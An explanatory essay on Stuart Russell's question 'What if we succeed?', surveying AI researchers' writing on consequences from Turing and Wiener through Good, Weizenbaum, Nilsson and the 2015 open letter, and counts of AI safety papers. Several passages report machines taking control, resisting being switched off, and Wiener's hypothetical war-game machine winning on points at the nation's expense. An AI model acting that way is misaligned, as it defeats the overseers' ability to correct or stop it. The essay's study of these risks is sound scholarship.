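# "What If We Succeed?": Why AI Research Puts Capability Before Consequences, and What Has Been Written About a World with Advanced AI

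## The question Stuart Russell put to his field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines that can perceive, learn, reason and act. The field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, and its pioneers wanted more than programs for single jobs such as playing chess. Two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted in 1957 that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Researchers have pursued that goal ever since. People disagree about whether those researchers have given comparable thought to what would happen if they succeeded.

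In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI researchers must ask "What if we succeed?" He said their literature seldom takes up the question and is "focused primarily on the pursuit of success rather than on its consequences".

Russell's claim is limited to the literature and leaves open what researchers think or say to each other. He wrote "seldom" rather than "never", and he named one exception, Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 to expect that machines would take control. Russell gave no count of papers and cited no survey, so the claim is his own judgment as an insider with four decades in the field. He also has a stake in the matter, since he founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, according to a TIME profile, to work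 on making AI systems beneficial to people.

### The textbook of 1995

Russell had already asked the question in print in 1995, when he and Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, published the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. One section of that first edition is headed "What if we do succeed?". In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that in 1994 the picture had seemed "fairly balanced" to him. The benefits for mankind could be enormous, but success might also mean massive unemployment, and there was a question of control. To illustrate the problem of control, he suggested imagining being a gorilla and asking whether one's ancestors should have produced humans. He pointed out that the comparison is inexact, because gorillas did not design humans. In 1994 he had no good explanation for why people would fail to control machines they had designed.

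At least one edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains a much harsher line, which Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes: superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, "might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig put a section on "Risks and Benefits of AI" in the opening chapter of the fourth edition, so students now meet the subject before the technical material. While Russell was working on a new edition, the NZ Herald reported him as admitting that he and Norvig "got it all wrong". His later essay suggests that he meant the habit of building machines around fixed objectives.

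The book partly counts against Russell's charge, because it has given many AI students the chance to read about the risks. According to its website, as TIME reported, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use it. But according to TIME's profile, Russell, who co-wrote the book, spent the first half of his career working on making AI more capable and became preoccupied with "What if we succeed?" only around 2013. He has described himself in his youth as a "pretty straightforward techno-optimist". A person can evidently write the question down and carry on as before, so not every mention of it in the literature is necessarily analysis.

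### Why ask before success arrives?

Russell saw no fundamental obstacle to machines that match people in every field, and he asked what evidence could ever show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He puts the economic value of such machines in the quadrillions of dollars, which gives companies and governments a strong reason to keep funding the research. If success is possible and funding will continue, he argued, researchers ought to ask what happens when they succeed. The argument doesn't depend on when that will be, so a reader can accept every step and still reply that it is too early to think about the consequences.

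A joke in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* bears on that reply. In TIME's retelling, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." An automatic response says that humanity is out of the office and will answer when it returns. The joke works because nobody who received such a warning would wait thirty years to start thinking about it.

As a picture of the problem, though, the email has faults that Russell himself has identified. He remarked in 2017 that comparisons with alien civilisations are inexact because nobody designs an alien civilisation. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he went further and called it a "conceptual trap" to treat AI systems as if they had landed in a spaceship and researchers had to make them safe afterwards, when in fact researchers choose what to build. The image also has humanity at large ignoring the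 message, whereas his 2022 charge is about what one profession has written.

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and more than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell. He told TIME that at the end of that month "humanity returned to the office", referring to public alarm and governments' new willingness to listen. Neither is a change in what AI researchers publish, so the remark does not withdraw his criticism of the field, but it does limit how broadly that criticism can be applied.

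### What counts as success

Russell defines success as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can. A system does not need to know a task beforehand if it can learn it quickly. Russell also includes "collections of humans" in the comparison, which raises the standard from what a capable person can do to what a company or research institute can do. The definition does not require a machine to be conscious or to think like a human.

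Russell does not expect machines to overtake people on a particular day. A single scale of intelligence is of little use because machines' abilities are so uneven. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. By the time machines could do every kind of mental work, they would already be far better than people at much of it. Some effects of success could therefore appear well before anyone agreed that AI had succeeded.

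Russell uses the word "consequences" in another sense in the same essay, where he writes that designers should measure an AI system's success by the real-world consequences of deploying it rather than by its accuracy. That standard applies to products, while his criticism of the field concerns the arrival of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI is the long-term goal of what researchers call capability work, which is research that aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply.

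Researchers disagree about how near this goal is, and so do Russell and Norvig, who wrote the textbook together. In 2022 Russell wrote that the field was not close. Language systems of the time processed thousands of times more text than any person had ever read, yet he found their understanding brittle and often parrot-like. He thought that conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, for example in making decisions over long timescales. A year later he told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. In July 2024 he told the safety researchers that Norvig believed the basic template of general-purpose AI already existed, much as the Wright brothers had the basic template of the aeroplane. Russell disagreed. He thought large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, might be a detour, and that making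 them bigger was not the answer. Developers have since released several more generations of models, so Russell's 2022 list of weaknesses does not show what systems can do in late 2026. In 1995 the two men wrote about success as a hypothetical, but by 2024 they disagreed about whether its basic design already existed.

Others doubt that human-level AI will come at all. David Leslie, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, praised the book's treatment of ethics but found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell had not convinced him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell, however, cites a survey to support his statement that the vast majority of AI researchers expect human-level, general-purpose AI within this century. He also quotes with approval the AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years.

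Russell uses an example from physics to warn against confident denials. He says Ernest Rutherford insisted that nobody would ever release the energy of the atom until the night before Leó Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction, so the official estimate went "from never to sixteen hours". It took another five or six years for anyone to demonstrate a chain reaction. Russell does not expect AI to move so suddenly, because it needs more than one breakthrough, but in 2017 he feared that five or six years' notice of superintelligent machines would be too little time to solve the problem of control. This is a single case that suits his argument well. Other predictions have put advances too early, as Simon and Newell did almost seventy years ago when they described what machines would do in the "visible future".

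### Three meanings of "consequences"

People who write about the consequences of AI may mean different kinds of work. Present-harms research is the study of damage from systems already in use, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Technical safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Post-success analysis is the study of what the economy, politics and human life would be like once general-purpose AI exists. All three are consequences analysis, but researchers in a field can concentrate on one and neglect another.

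Autonomous weapons show how researchers can focus on present harms while leaving the other subjects untouched. In early 2020, Russell discussed these weapons in a Carnegie Council interview with Alex Woodson, an editor there. By then, a Turkish manufacturer was advertising a drone that could track people, recognise faces and strike autonomously. Russell's main objection was that such weapons are scalable. When no human has to press a button for each killing, an attacker can kill a very large number of people with little more effort than it takes to kill one. Because this requires neither a clever weapon nor a malfunction, Russell wanted to keep the matter separate from his worry about losing control of intelligent machines. By his account, most leading AI researchers had signed an open letter against these weapons, though the field's main American association, whose charter includes the phrase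 "beneficial use", had for years avoided taking a position. Researchers could sign the letter without considering what would happen if general-purpose AI arrived.

Russell's own technical work illustrates another gap. He and his colleagues study machines that are uncertain about what people want and must learn it from human behaviour. They have proved that such a machine has no incentive to prevent a person from switching it off. In the 2022 essay, he supposes that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle of this sort, and argues that humanity would still not necessarily be "home free". Someone might deliberately deploy a badly designed system, or people might hand the management of their civilisation to machines and grow feebler, as E. M. Forster imagined in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. A theorem about off switches has no bearing on either possibility, and a technical safety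 researcher could work on such theorems for an entire career without considering either possibility.

Writing about what follows success can also neglect the safety problem. When Russell estimates what general-purpose AI would be worth, he imagines machines that raise living standards everywhere and put a whole organisation of software agents and robots at each person's disposal. The estimate sets politics and economics aside and assumes that the machines do what people ask, which treats the safety problem as already solved. Russell takes up that problem a few paragraphs later, but another writer might stop at the estimate.

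These distinctions also make Russell's complaint more precise. He lists surveillance, disinformation, bias and autonomous weapons as concerns that AI already raises, and says that the other contributors to the same volume deal with such issues "admirably", as part of a trend he calls "lamentably only recent". His own concern is with general-purpose AI. He therefore concedes that present harms were getting attention, but he found work on the consequences of success missing. He counts the loss of human control among those consequences, so his complaint covers part of technical safety research as well as post-success analysis.

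### Three questions for the evidence

Russell's charge could be accurate about analysis of what follows success but wrong about present harms, or it could have been right in 2022 and be out of date now. Whether it is true also depends partly on what counts as AI literature. Russell himself cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, so he knew that people outside computer science had written about success. A fair test therefore has to look at what AI researchers themselves have published, said in surveys and done when a conference or an employer gave them reason to consider consequences.

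If the charge holds, it needs an explanation. Russell was already puzzling over his colleagues' silence in 2017. He wondered whether it was inertia, or whether engineers were on a "rail" of moving technology forward and did not think about where it led. He also considered that he might be wrong and the problem less serious than he believed. He had gone through the arguments for ignoring it and concluded that none held up; they struck him as defensive reactions. Russell is one party to the dispute, and a low number of papers cannot by itself confirm his view, since researchers may also leave a subject alone for good reasons.

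Another question is what the existing analysis has covered, whoever wrote it. A shortage of papers by AI researchers would do less damage if economists, philosophers and forecasters had worked through the same questions, but more if those writers had to rely on assumptions about the machines that only AI researchers can check.

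## What AI researchers wrote about consequences, 1951 to 2015

Alan Turing, the one exception Russell named, made his remarks about machines taking control on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Russell calls the occasion a lecture to a learned society, which makes it sound more academic than it was. The programme was produced in Manchester, and each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

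Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, mostly defended the idea that a machine could think. He considered what would follow if people built such machines only at the end. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought the fear was probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He also expected the machines to soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he wrote, people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not say when or how this would happen, or what anyone should do about it.

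King's College, Cambridge, keeps Turing's ten-page typescript of the talk. There is little sign that the talk influenced the people who were then building machines. I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in 1962 that Turing's 1950 paper on whether a computer could think had probably provoked some of the work on learning machines, but he did not mention the talk.

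### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

A fuller treatment, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), appeared in *Science* in May 1960. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which he thought had led many people to dismiss the dangers too easily.

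Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as the pieces it has lost and the mobility of those that remain, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of learning, such programs could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they were no longer under their maker's "completely effective control", even though the maker had chosen every factor they could use.

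The danger Wiener described requires only a machine that acts faster than people can follow, not general-purpose AI. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. An off switch would then be of little use, because the operator would learn too late that he should have pressed it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

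Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example was a machine trained for nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener advised people to make sure beforehand that the goal they gave such a machine was what they really wanted, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

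Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting machines that were both clever and obedient. He wrote that slave owners had wanted the same of their slaves, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. At the end of the article, he acknowledged that each scientist sees only a small part of a process that lasts for generations, but he thought scientists must still use their full imagination to examine where their new powers might lead. Russell asked much the same of AI researchers 62 years later.

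Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a well-known checkers program that learned from its own play, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules, and that unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He thought anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

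Samuel's reply does not answer the bottle factory example, in which a machine with no will of its own ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel had a stronger case against Wiener's comparison with slaves, because a slave has wishes that conflict with the master's, and Wiener had not shown that a machine would have any. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that the slogan about computers doing only what people program them to do had "begun to wear thin", partly because computers could by then play draughts.

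Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, published in a journal for social scientists, begins by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer about automation. He called Wiener's later worry an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He also said that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he underestimated what computers would be able to do. In an earlier draft, Samuel even supposed that Wiener would have worried more had he foreseen the recent progress. So Samuel accepted that machines had become far more capable than Wiener expected, but did not see this as a reason for concern. The benefits computers had brought by 1981 are fair evidence against a fear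 of computers in general, but they have less bearing on machines much more capable than those of 1981.

The dispute reached the general public. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he attributed the danger to intellectual laziness. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, traced the fear back through Frankenstein's monster to the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had also used. Within the field, Wiener's paper seems to have had no comparable following. Decades later, in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, pointed out that parts of the paper overlapped strongly with the forum's themes.

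### Good and the last invention

In his 1962 essay, Good assumed that AI research would succeed and considered what would come next. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but getting from there to a baby Newton would cost only a little extra. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than ever before.

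Good also listed social consequences. Curing disease would cause overpopulation, and cheap robots would cause unemployment. He thought the machines would need to make political and economic suggestions to compensate for the problems their existence had created. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would hold a summit and decide to connect to each other, which might even lead to world government. He guessed all this would happen in 1978, but allowed that he might be wrong and that the machines might be merely "fantastically useful" for jobs such as finding information.

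Good wrote playfully and gave the politics a few sentences. He did not explain why two states would let their machines merge during the Cold War, or who would decide whether a machine's advice was sensible. In the same volume, Oliver Selfridge, another early AI researcher, dealt with mass unemployment in one paragraph. He suggested that being unemployed was harder than most jobs and that society should pay for it accordingly, so that people would willingly give up half their pay to work.

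Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. One of them was part of the AI sessions at an engineering conference, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, so he was addressing people in the field. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

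The argument assumes that each machine can design a successor that is better by a worthwhile amount. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, progress might slow instead of exploding, and Good's definition does not rule this out. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it probably did not.

Good concluded from this argument that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop this condition. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), for instance, quotes the line about the last invention but omits the condition. The line then reads as a promise, although Good made it depend on a problem he did not solve. In the same passage he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside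 science fiction, a complaint very close to the one Russell made 57 years later.

People now cite Good's paper for its warning, but it is mainly about capability. According to its table of contents, the part on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of some fifty pages. Most of the rest is about how to build such a machine, with sections on meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells.

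### Asking the experts in 1972 and 1973

At the third international conference on AI, in 1973, Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute presented a sixteen-page study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They polled AI experts by the Delphi method, in which panelists answer a questionnaire in several rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. The experts forecast when particular AI products would arrive, and the researchers then considered how those products might affect society.

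Unlike Turing, Wiener and Good, who each speculated alone, the study used the judgement of a group and split "AI" into separate products, each with its own date. This makes the forecasts easier to check and more relevant to decisions a government or company might have to make. But people who know how to build a product do not necessarily know what it will do to employment or politics, and rounds of revision can push a panel towards agreement without making it more accurate.

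The study by Firschein and colleagues appears to have had few readers. In May 2016, 43 years after it was published, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, listed only one citation to it. Citation databases miss many older references, so the true number is probably higher, but this count does not suggest that the paper started a line of research.

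Another poll from the same period, reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises the results. Most respondents thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

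According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the poll took place in 1972 and had 67 respondents, all British or American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It is unclear how they were chosen, so the percentages may not represent the field. Still, nearly half of them saw more than a negligible risk, which suggests that at least some AI researchers had thought about the consequences of success. Very few of the respondents published anything about the risk.

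Firschein and his co-authors printed a table that appears to come from this poll, and compilers of AI forecasts later counted it as a second survey. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* identifies the mistake. People who returned to these old polls were usually interested in the predicted dates of human-level AI, and paid less attention to what the experts of 1972 thought would happen after it arrived. Muehlhauser (2016), for example, reviewed past forecasts for a charitable foundation to learn how far to trust predictions of the arrival date.

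### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

The sharpest dispute of the period was about what researchers should build. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs into automatic therapy.

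In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He granted that machines might become very capable, but objected that their intelligence would always be alien to human concerns because it would not come from living a human life. He therefore ruled out giving computers any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, such as therapist or judge. He also asked researchers to avoid work with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless it met a real human need. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to eavesdrop on conversations.

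John McCarthy, who had named the field, titled his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". He found it moralistic and incoherent, and saw it as part of a wider attack on science. He thought using a computer program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, but nobody knew how to write one that did. He also distrusted the way Weizenbaum laid down rules, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He thought critics who wanted to restrict research should say exactly what they wanted to forbid and why.

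According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". For McCarthy, a machine that judged as well as the best judges would be a good judge, but Weizenbaum thought it would still be wrong to put it on the bench, because a defendant is owed a decision by someone who knows what it is to be human. Better machines could not settle this disagreement, since Weizenbaum's objection applies even to a perfect one.

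McCarthy had the stronger argument about vagueness. "Respect, understanding and love" gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to take on a project, and speech recognition has since helped many people who cannot type. But his own standard, whether a program cures patients, applies to one use at a time and leaves out what happens to a society that hands over many such roles at once. Neither man wrote much about that, although both took the consequences of AI more seriously than colleagues who wrote nothing about them.

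### Nilsson on income without jobs

Nils Nilsson, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, wrote about AI's economic effects in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income", a 1984 *AI Magazine* article. He assumed that AI would eventually do most paid work. Many economists replied to such predictions that new technology had always created new jobs, but Nilsson doubted that this would continue once machines could do those jobs too.

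He did not regard the loss of jobs as bad in itself. He reasoned that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present work, so they ought to welcome machines that could take it over. He thought they did not because people depend on their jobs for income, and many also depend on them for their sense of worth. He proposed loosening the tie between income and employment, so that people could share in what the machines produced without working for it. He looked to activities that people find worthwhile without being paid as another source of self-worth.

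Nilsson, a prominent AI researcher, was writing in the field's own magazine about what would follow if AI succeeded. He explained what would have to change and admitted that moving to such an economy would be difficult. He was less clear about why the machines' owners would agree to share the proceeds. His article did not lead AI researchers to study the subject regularly, and soon afterwards the field entered one of its "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed.

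### The 2008–09 panel and the 2015 letter

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. More than twenty researchers took part, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. They worked in three groups and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had drawn up guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975.

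One group examined how fast AI might advance and whether people could lose control of it. A second looked at disruptive advances in the nearer term, such as threats to privacy and criminal use of AI, and a third at ethical and legal problems, including who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm. The panel's interim report of August 2009 recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" (a point after which machine progress would run beyond human understanding) and large-scale loss of control. The members thought futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on such outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems. They still favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted the public to hear why AI scientists were relatively comfortable.

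The panel shows that senior researchers had considered Good's argument and were mostly unconvinced. It is weaker evidence that the argument is wrong, because the members were experts in building AI systems and the report gave their opinions without a detailed rebuttal. An association of AI researchers also has an interest in reassuring the public, though Horvitz could have avoided the subject if reassurance had been his only aim.

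The mood had changed by January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, Horvitz and many other well-known AI researchers. Its central demand was that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and it did not ask anyone to slow down.

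Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out the details in an accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their short-term list began with economics: forecasting which jobs AI would affect, studying disruption in other markets, designing policies to soften the harm and finding better measures of economic welfare. Law and ethics came next, with liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of AI researchers. The rest was computer science, under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that the specification is what people want), security (protecting the system from attackers) and control (being able to correct the system once it is running).

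For the long term, the document kept only those four technical headings and left out economics and law. Its questions included how to verify a system that can modify itself and how to design one that will not resist being switched off. The best-known call for research on the consequences of AI, which Russell helped write, thus treated the arrival of very capable machines almost entirely as a problem of technical safety. This was partly practical, since the document was addressed to computer scientists and was meant to propose work they could do. But it contained little about how people might live once the machines were safe.

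### What a list of famous texts can prove

Between 1951 and 2015, prominent researchers repeatedly asked what would happen if AI succeeded. They included a founder of computer science and two presidents of the American AI association. Russell's claim that the field "seldom" asked this question is hard to judge from this record, because a list of notable texts doesn't show how many others left the subject out.

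The list is also biased because people compile it by looking for early writings that resemble present worries, as the LessWrong contributor did with Wiener. A dull 1968 paper on the social effects of computers would be much less likely to turn up. The list might therefore understate how much researchers wrote, while making the subject look more central to the field than it was.

Most of these texts led to little further work. Turing gave the matter a few sentences, Wiener four pages of a journal and Good a small part of a long paper. Nilsson's proposals did not become a research programme, and almost nobody followed up the 1973 study for years. In each case the next person to raise the question more or less started again. This fits Russell's complaint fairly well, but a handful of cases is a weak basis for judging a field that published many thousands of papers over the same decades. Finding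 out what share of those papers dealt with consequences would require a count.

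## What counts of research papers show

Since 2021, several groups have estimated the share of AI papers that deal with safety or society, with results ranging from about 2% to 16%. Such an estimate requires deciding which papers qualify and sorting more of them than one person could read. The results differ mainly because the groups looked for different things in different collections of papers.

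### How a paper comes to be counted

The simplest method is to search for keywords, but it works badly on its own because many terms have several uses and authors often choose different terms for the same topic. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, left "distributional shift" off their list of keywords. The phrase names a recognised safety problem, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, but researchers also use it in many other parts of machine learning. They therefore used keywords only to make a first selection. From groups of papers that cite one another, they kept 42 mostly AI groups in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword. They then screened titles and abstracts by hand, which left eight groups containing 15,197 papers. Almost 30% of those papers belonged to a single group on adversarial examples,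 which are inputs designed to make a system fail.

Another approach is to have people label a sample, then train a program called a classifier to imitate their labels on everything else. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained one on articles that staff had labelled as about safety or not. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained theirs on about 1,000 labelled sentences and reported an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are relevant with the share of relevant sentences that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

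A classifier can score well in a test and still give a poor estimate of the share of relevant papers. Suppose it finds 90% of the relevant papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a collection of 1,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant, it flags 90 of those and 45 others, so it reports a share of 13.5% instead of 10%. This error becomes proportionally larger as the subject gets rarer. Markus and colleagues chose half of their labelled sentences because they contained words such as "fairness" or "privacy". Their test sentences therefore probably had more societal content than ordinary papers do, and the score of 0.93 may overstate the classifier's accuracy on those papers.

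More recently, researchers have used large language models to sort papers, which requires written instructions but no labelled examples. In 2026 a team did this for every paper accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to sort papers about generative AI from five companies and six American universities. The method is quick, but a title and abstract rarely mention a discussion of risks that comes near the end of a paper.

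For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and four colleagues read the main non-technical parts of 100 papers line by line and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They argued that keyword searches and simple classifiers favour whatever is easy to spot and miss what authors express more subtly. When two of them annotated the same paper for its values, they agreed on 87% of their decisions, but a measure that allows for chance agreement was only 0.45, which counts as moderate. Agreement was higher on whether a paper mentioned a social need or a possible harm.

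Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, had people label 1,032 sentences for ten values and then compared automatic methods for detecting them. Plain word lists, an older method, beat a language model on at least five of the ten, with F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.88.

The counts depend at least as much on the definition as on the method. ETO would count a paper on racial bias in face recognition as safety research, because its definition covers undesired bias, but the 2026 team's model would probably have put it under ethics and fairness, outside the safety total. Markus and colleagues could count a paper on finding tumours in medical scans as societal, because they told their annotators to include public health, although most people would call it capability work. They would also almost certainly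 include papers on how large-scale use of AI might destabilise certain types of government, which ETO expressly leaves out.

### Four shares and why they differ

ETO's *The state of global AI research* uses the largest collection, which covers articles with an English title or abstract. The table shows its result alongside three others.

| Count | Papers | Years | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
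| ETO | About 1.2 million AI articles | 2017–2022 | Trained classifier | 2% on safety |
| Markus and colleagues | 101,919 papers from the preprint site arXiv | 2014–2024 | Language model to extract the main question, trained classifier to label it | 12% with a societal main question; 8% for teams of computer scientists only |
| Conference classification of 2026 | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 (no NeurIPS yet for 2026) | Language model | 4.2% on safety; 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026 |
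| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI | January 2020 – March 2025 | Language model | 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers on safety and reliability |

ETO's share is the lowest even though its broad definition of safety includes explainability, bias and robustness as well as the control of AI systems. This is probably because its collection is so large, with papers from all over the world on everything from robotics to routine applications of computer vision. Semafor, which first reported the 2% figure, gave 5% for papers with American authors and 1% for papers from China. The number of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, so safety's share nearly doubled from a very low level.

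Semafor pointed out that ETO's parent research centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure suits a funder who wants more safety research. But ETO chose a broad definition, and a narrower one would have made the share even smaller.

ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether, more than twice the earlier count of about 24,000 (2% of 1.2 million). Over the same years, American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%. The newer figures don't include a matching total for all AI research, so it is unclear whether safety's share rose again. Part of the increase may come from improvements to the underlying database, which ETO described in *Announcing Updates to the Research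 Almanac*.

The 12% that Markus and colleagues found looks much more favourable to the field, but it is weaker evidence of attention to consequences than it seems. Under their codebook, even a brief mention of a societal matter counts, such as the use of political tweets as data, and medical imaging was among the most common topics in the material they classed as societal. One of their four categories of paper was "Computers and Society", where a technical author is least likely to publish. The 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists is therefore the better test of Russell's charge, though it uses the same broad definition. The share was 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars and nobody from the natural sciences or medicine.

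These levels also depend on the classifier's threshold. By default, it flagged a sentence when the estimated probability of societal content was at least 0.5. When Markus and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8, the average share of flagged sentences in computer scientists' papers fell from 7.7% to 4.3%, but the ranking of the teams stayed the same. Their paper also gives 26% as the societal share of all sentences, which is hard to reconcile with averages of between 8% and 21% for every type of team. The comparison between teams is therefore more reliable than any of the absolute figures.

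Markus and colleagues saw no clear trend over ten years in the overall share of AI research that deals with society, but computer scientists now do more of that writing. Teams of computer scientists produced 49% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26% to 4%.

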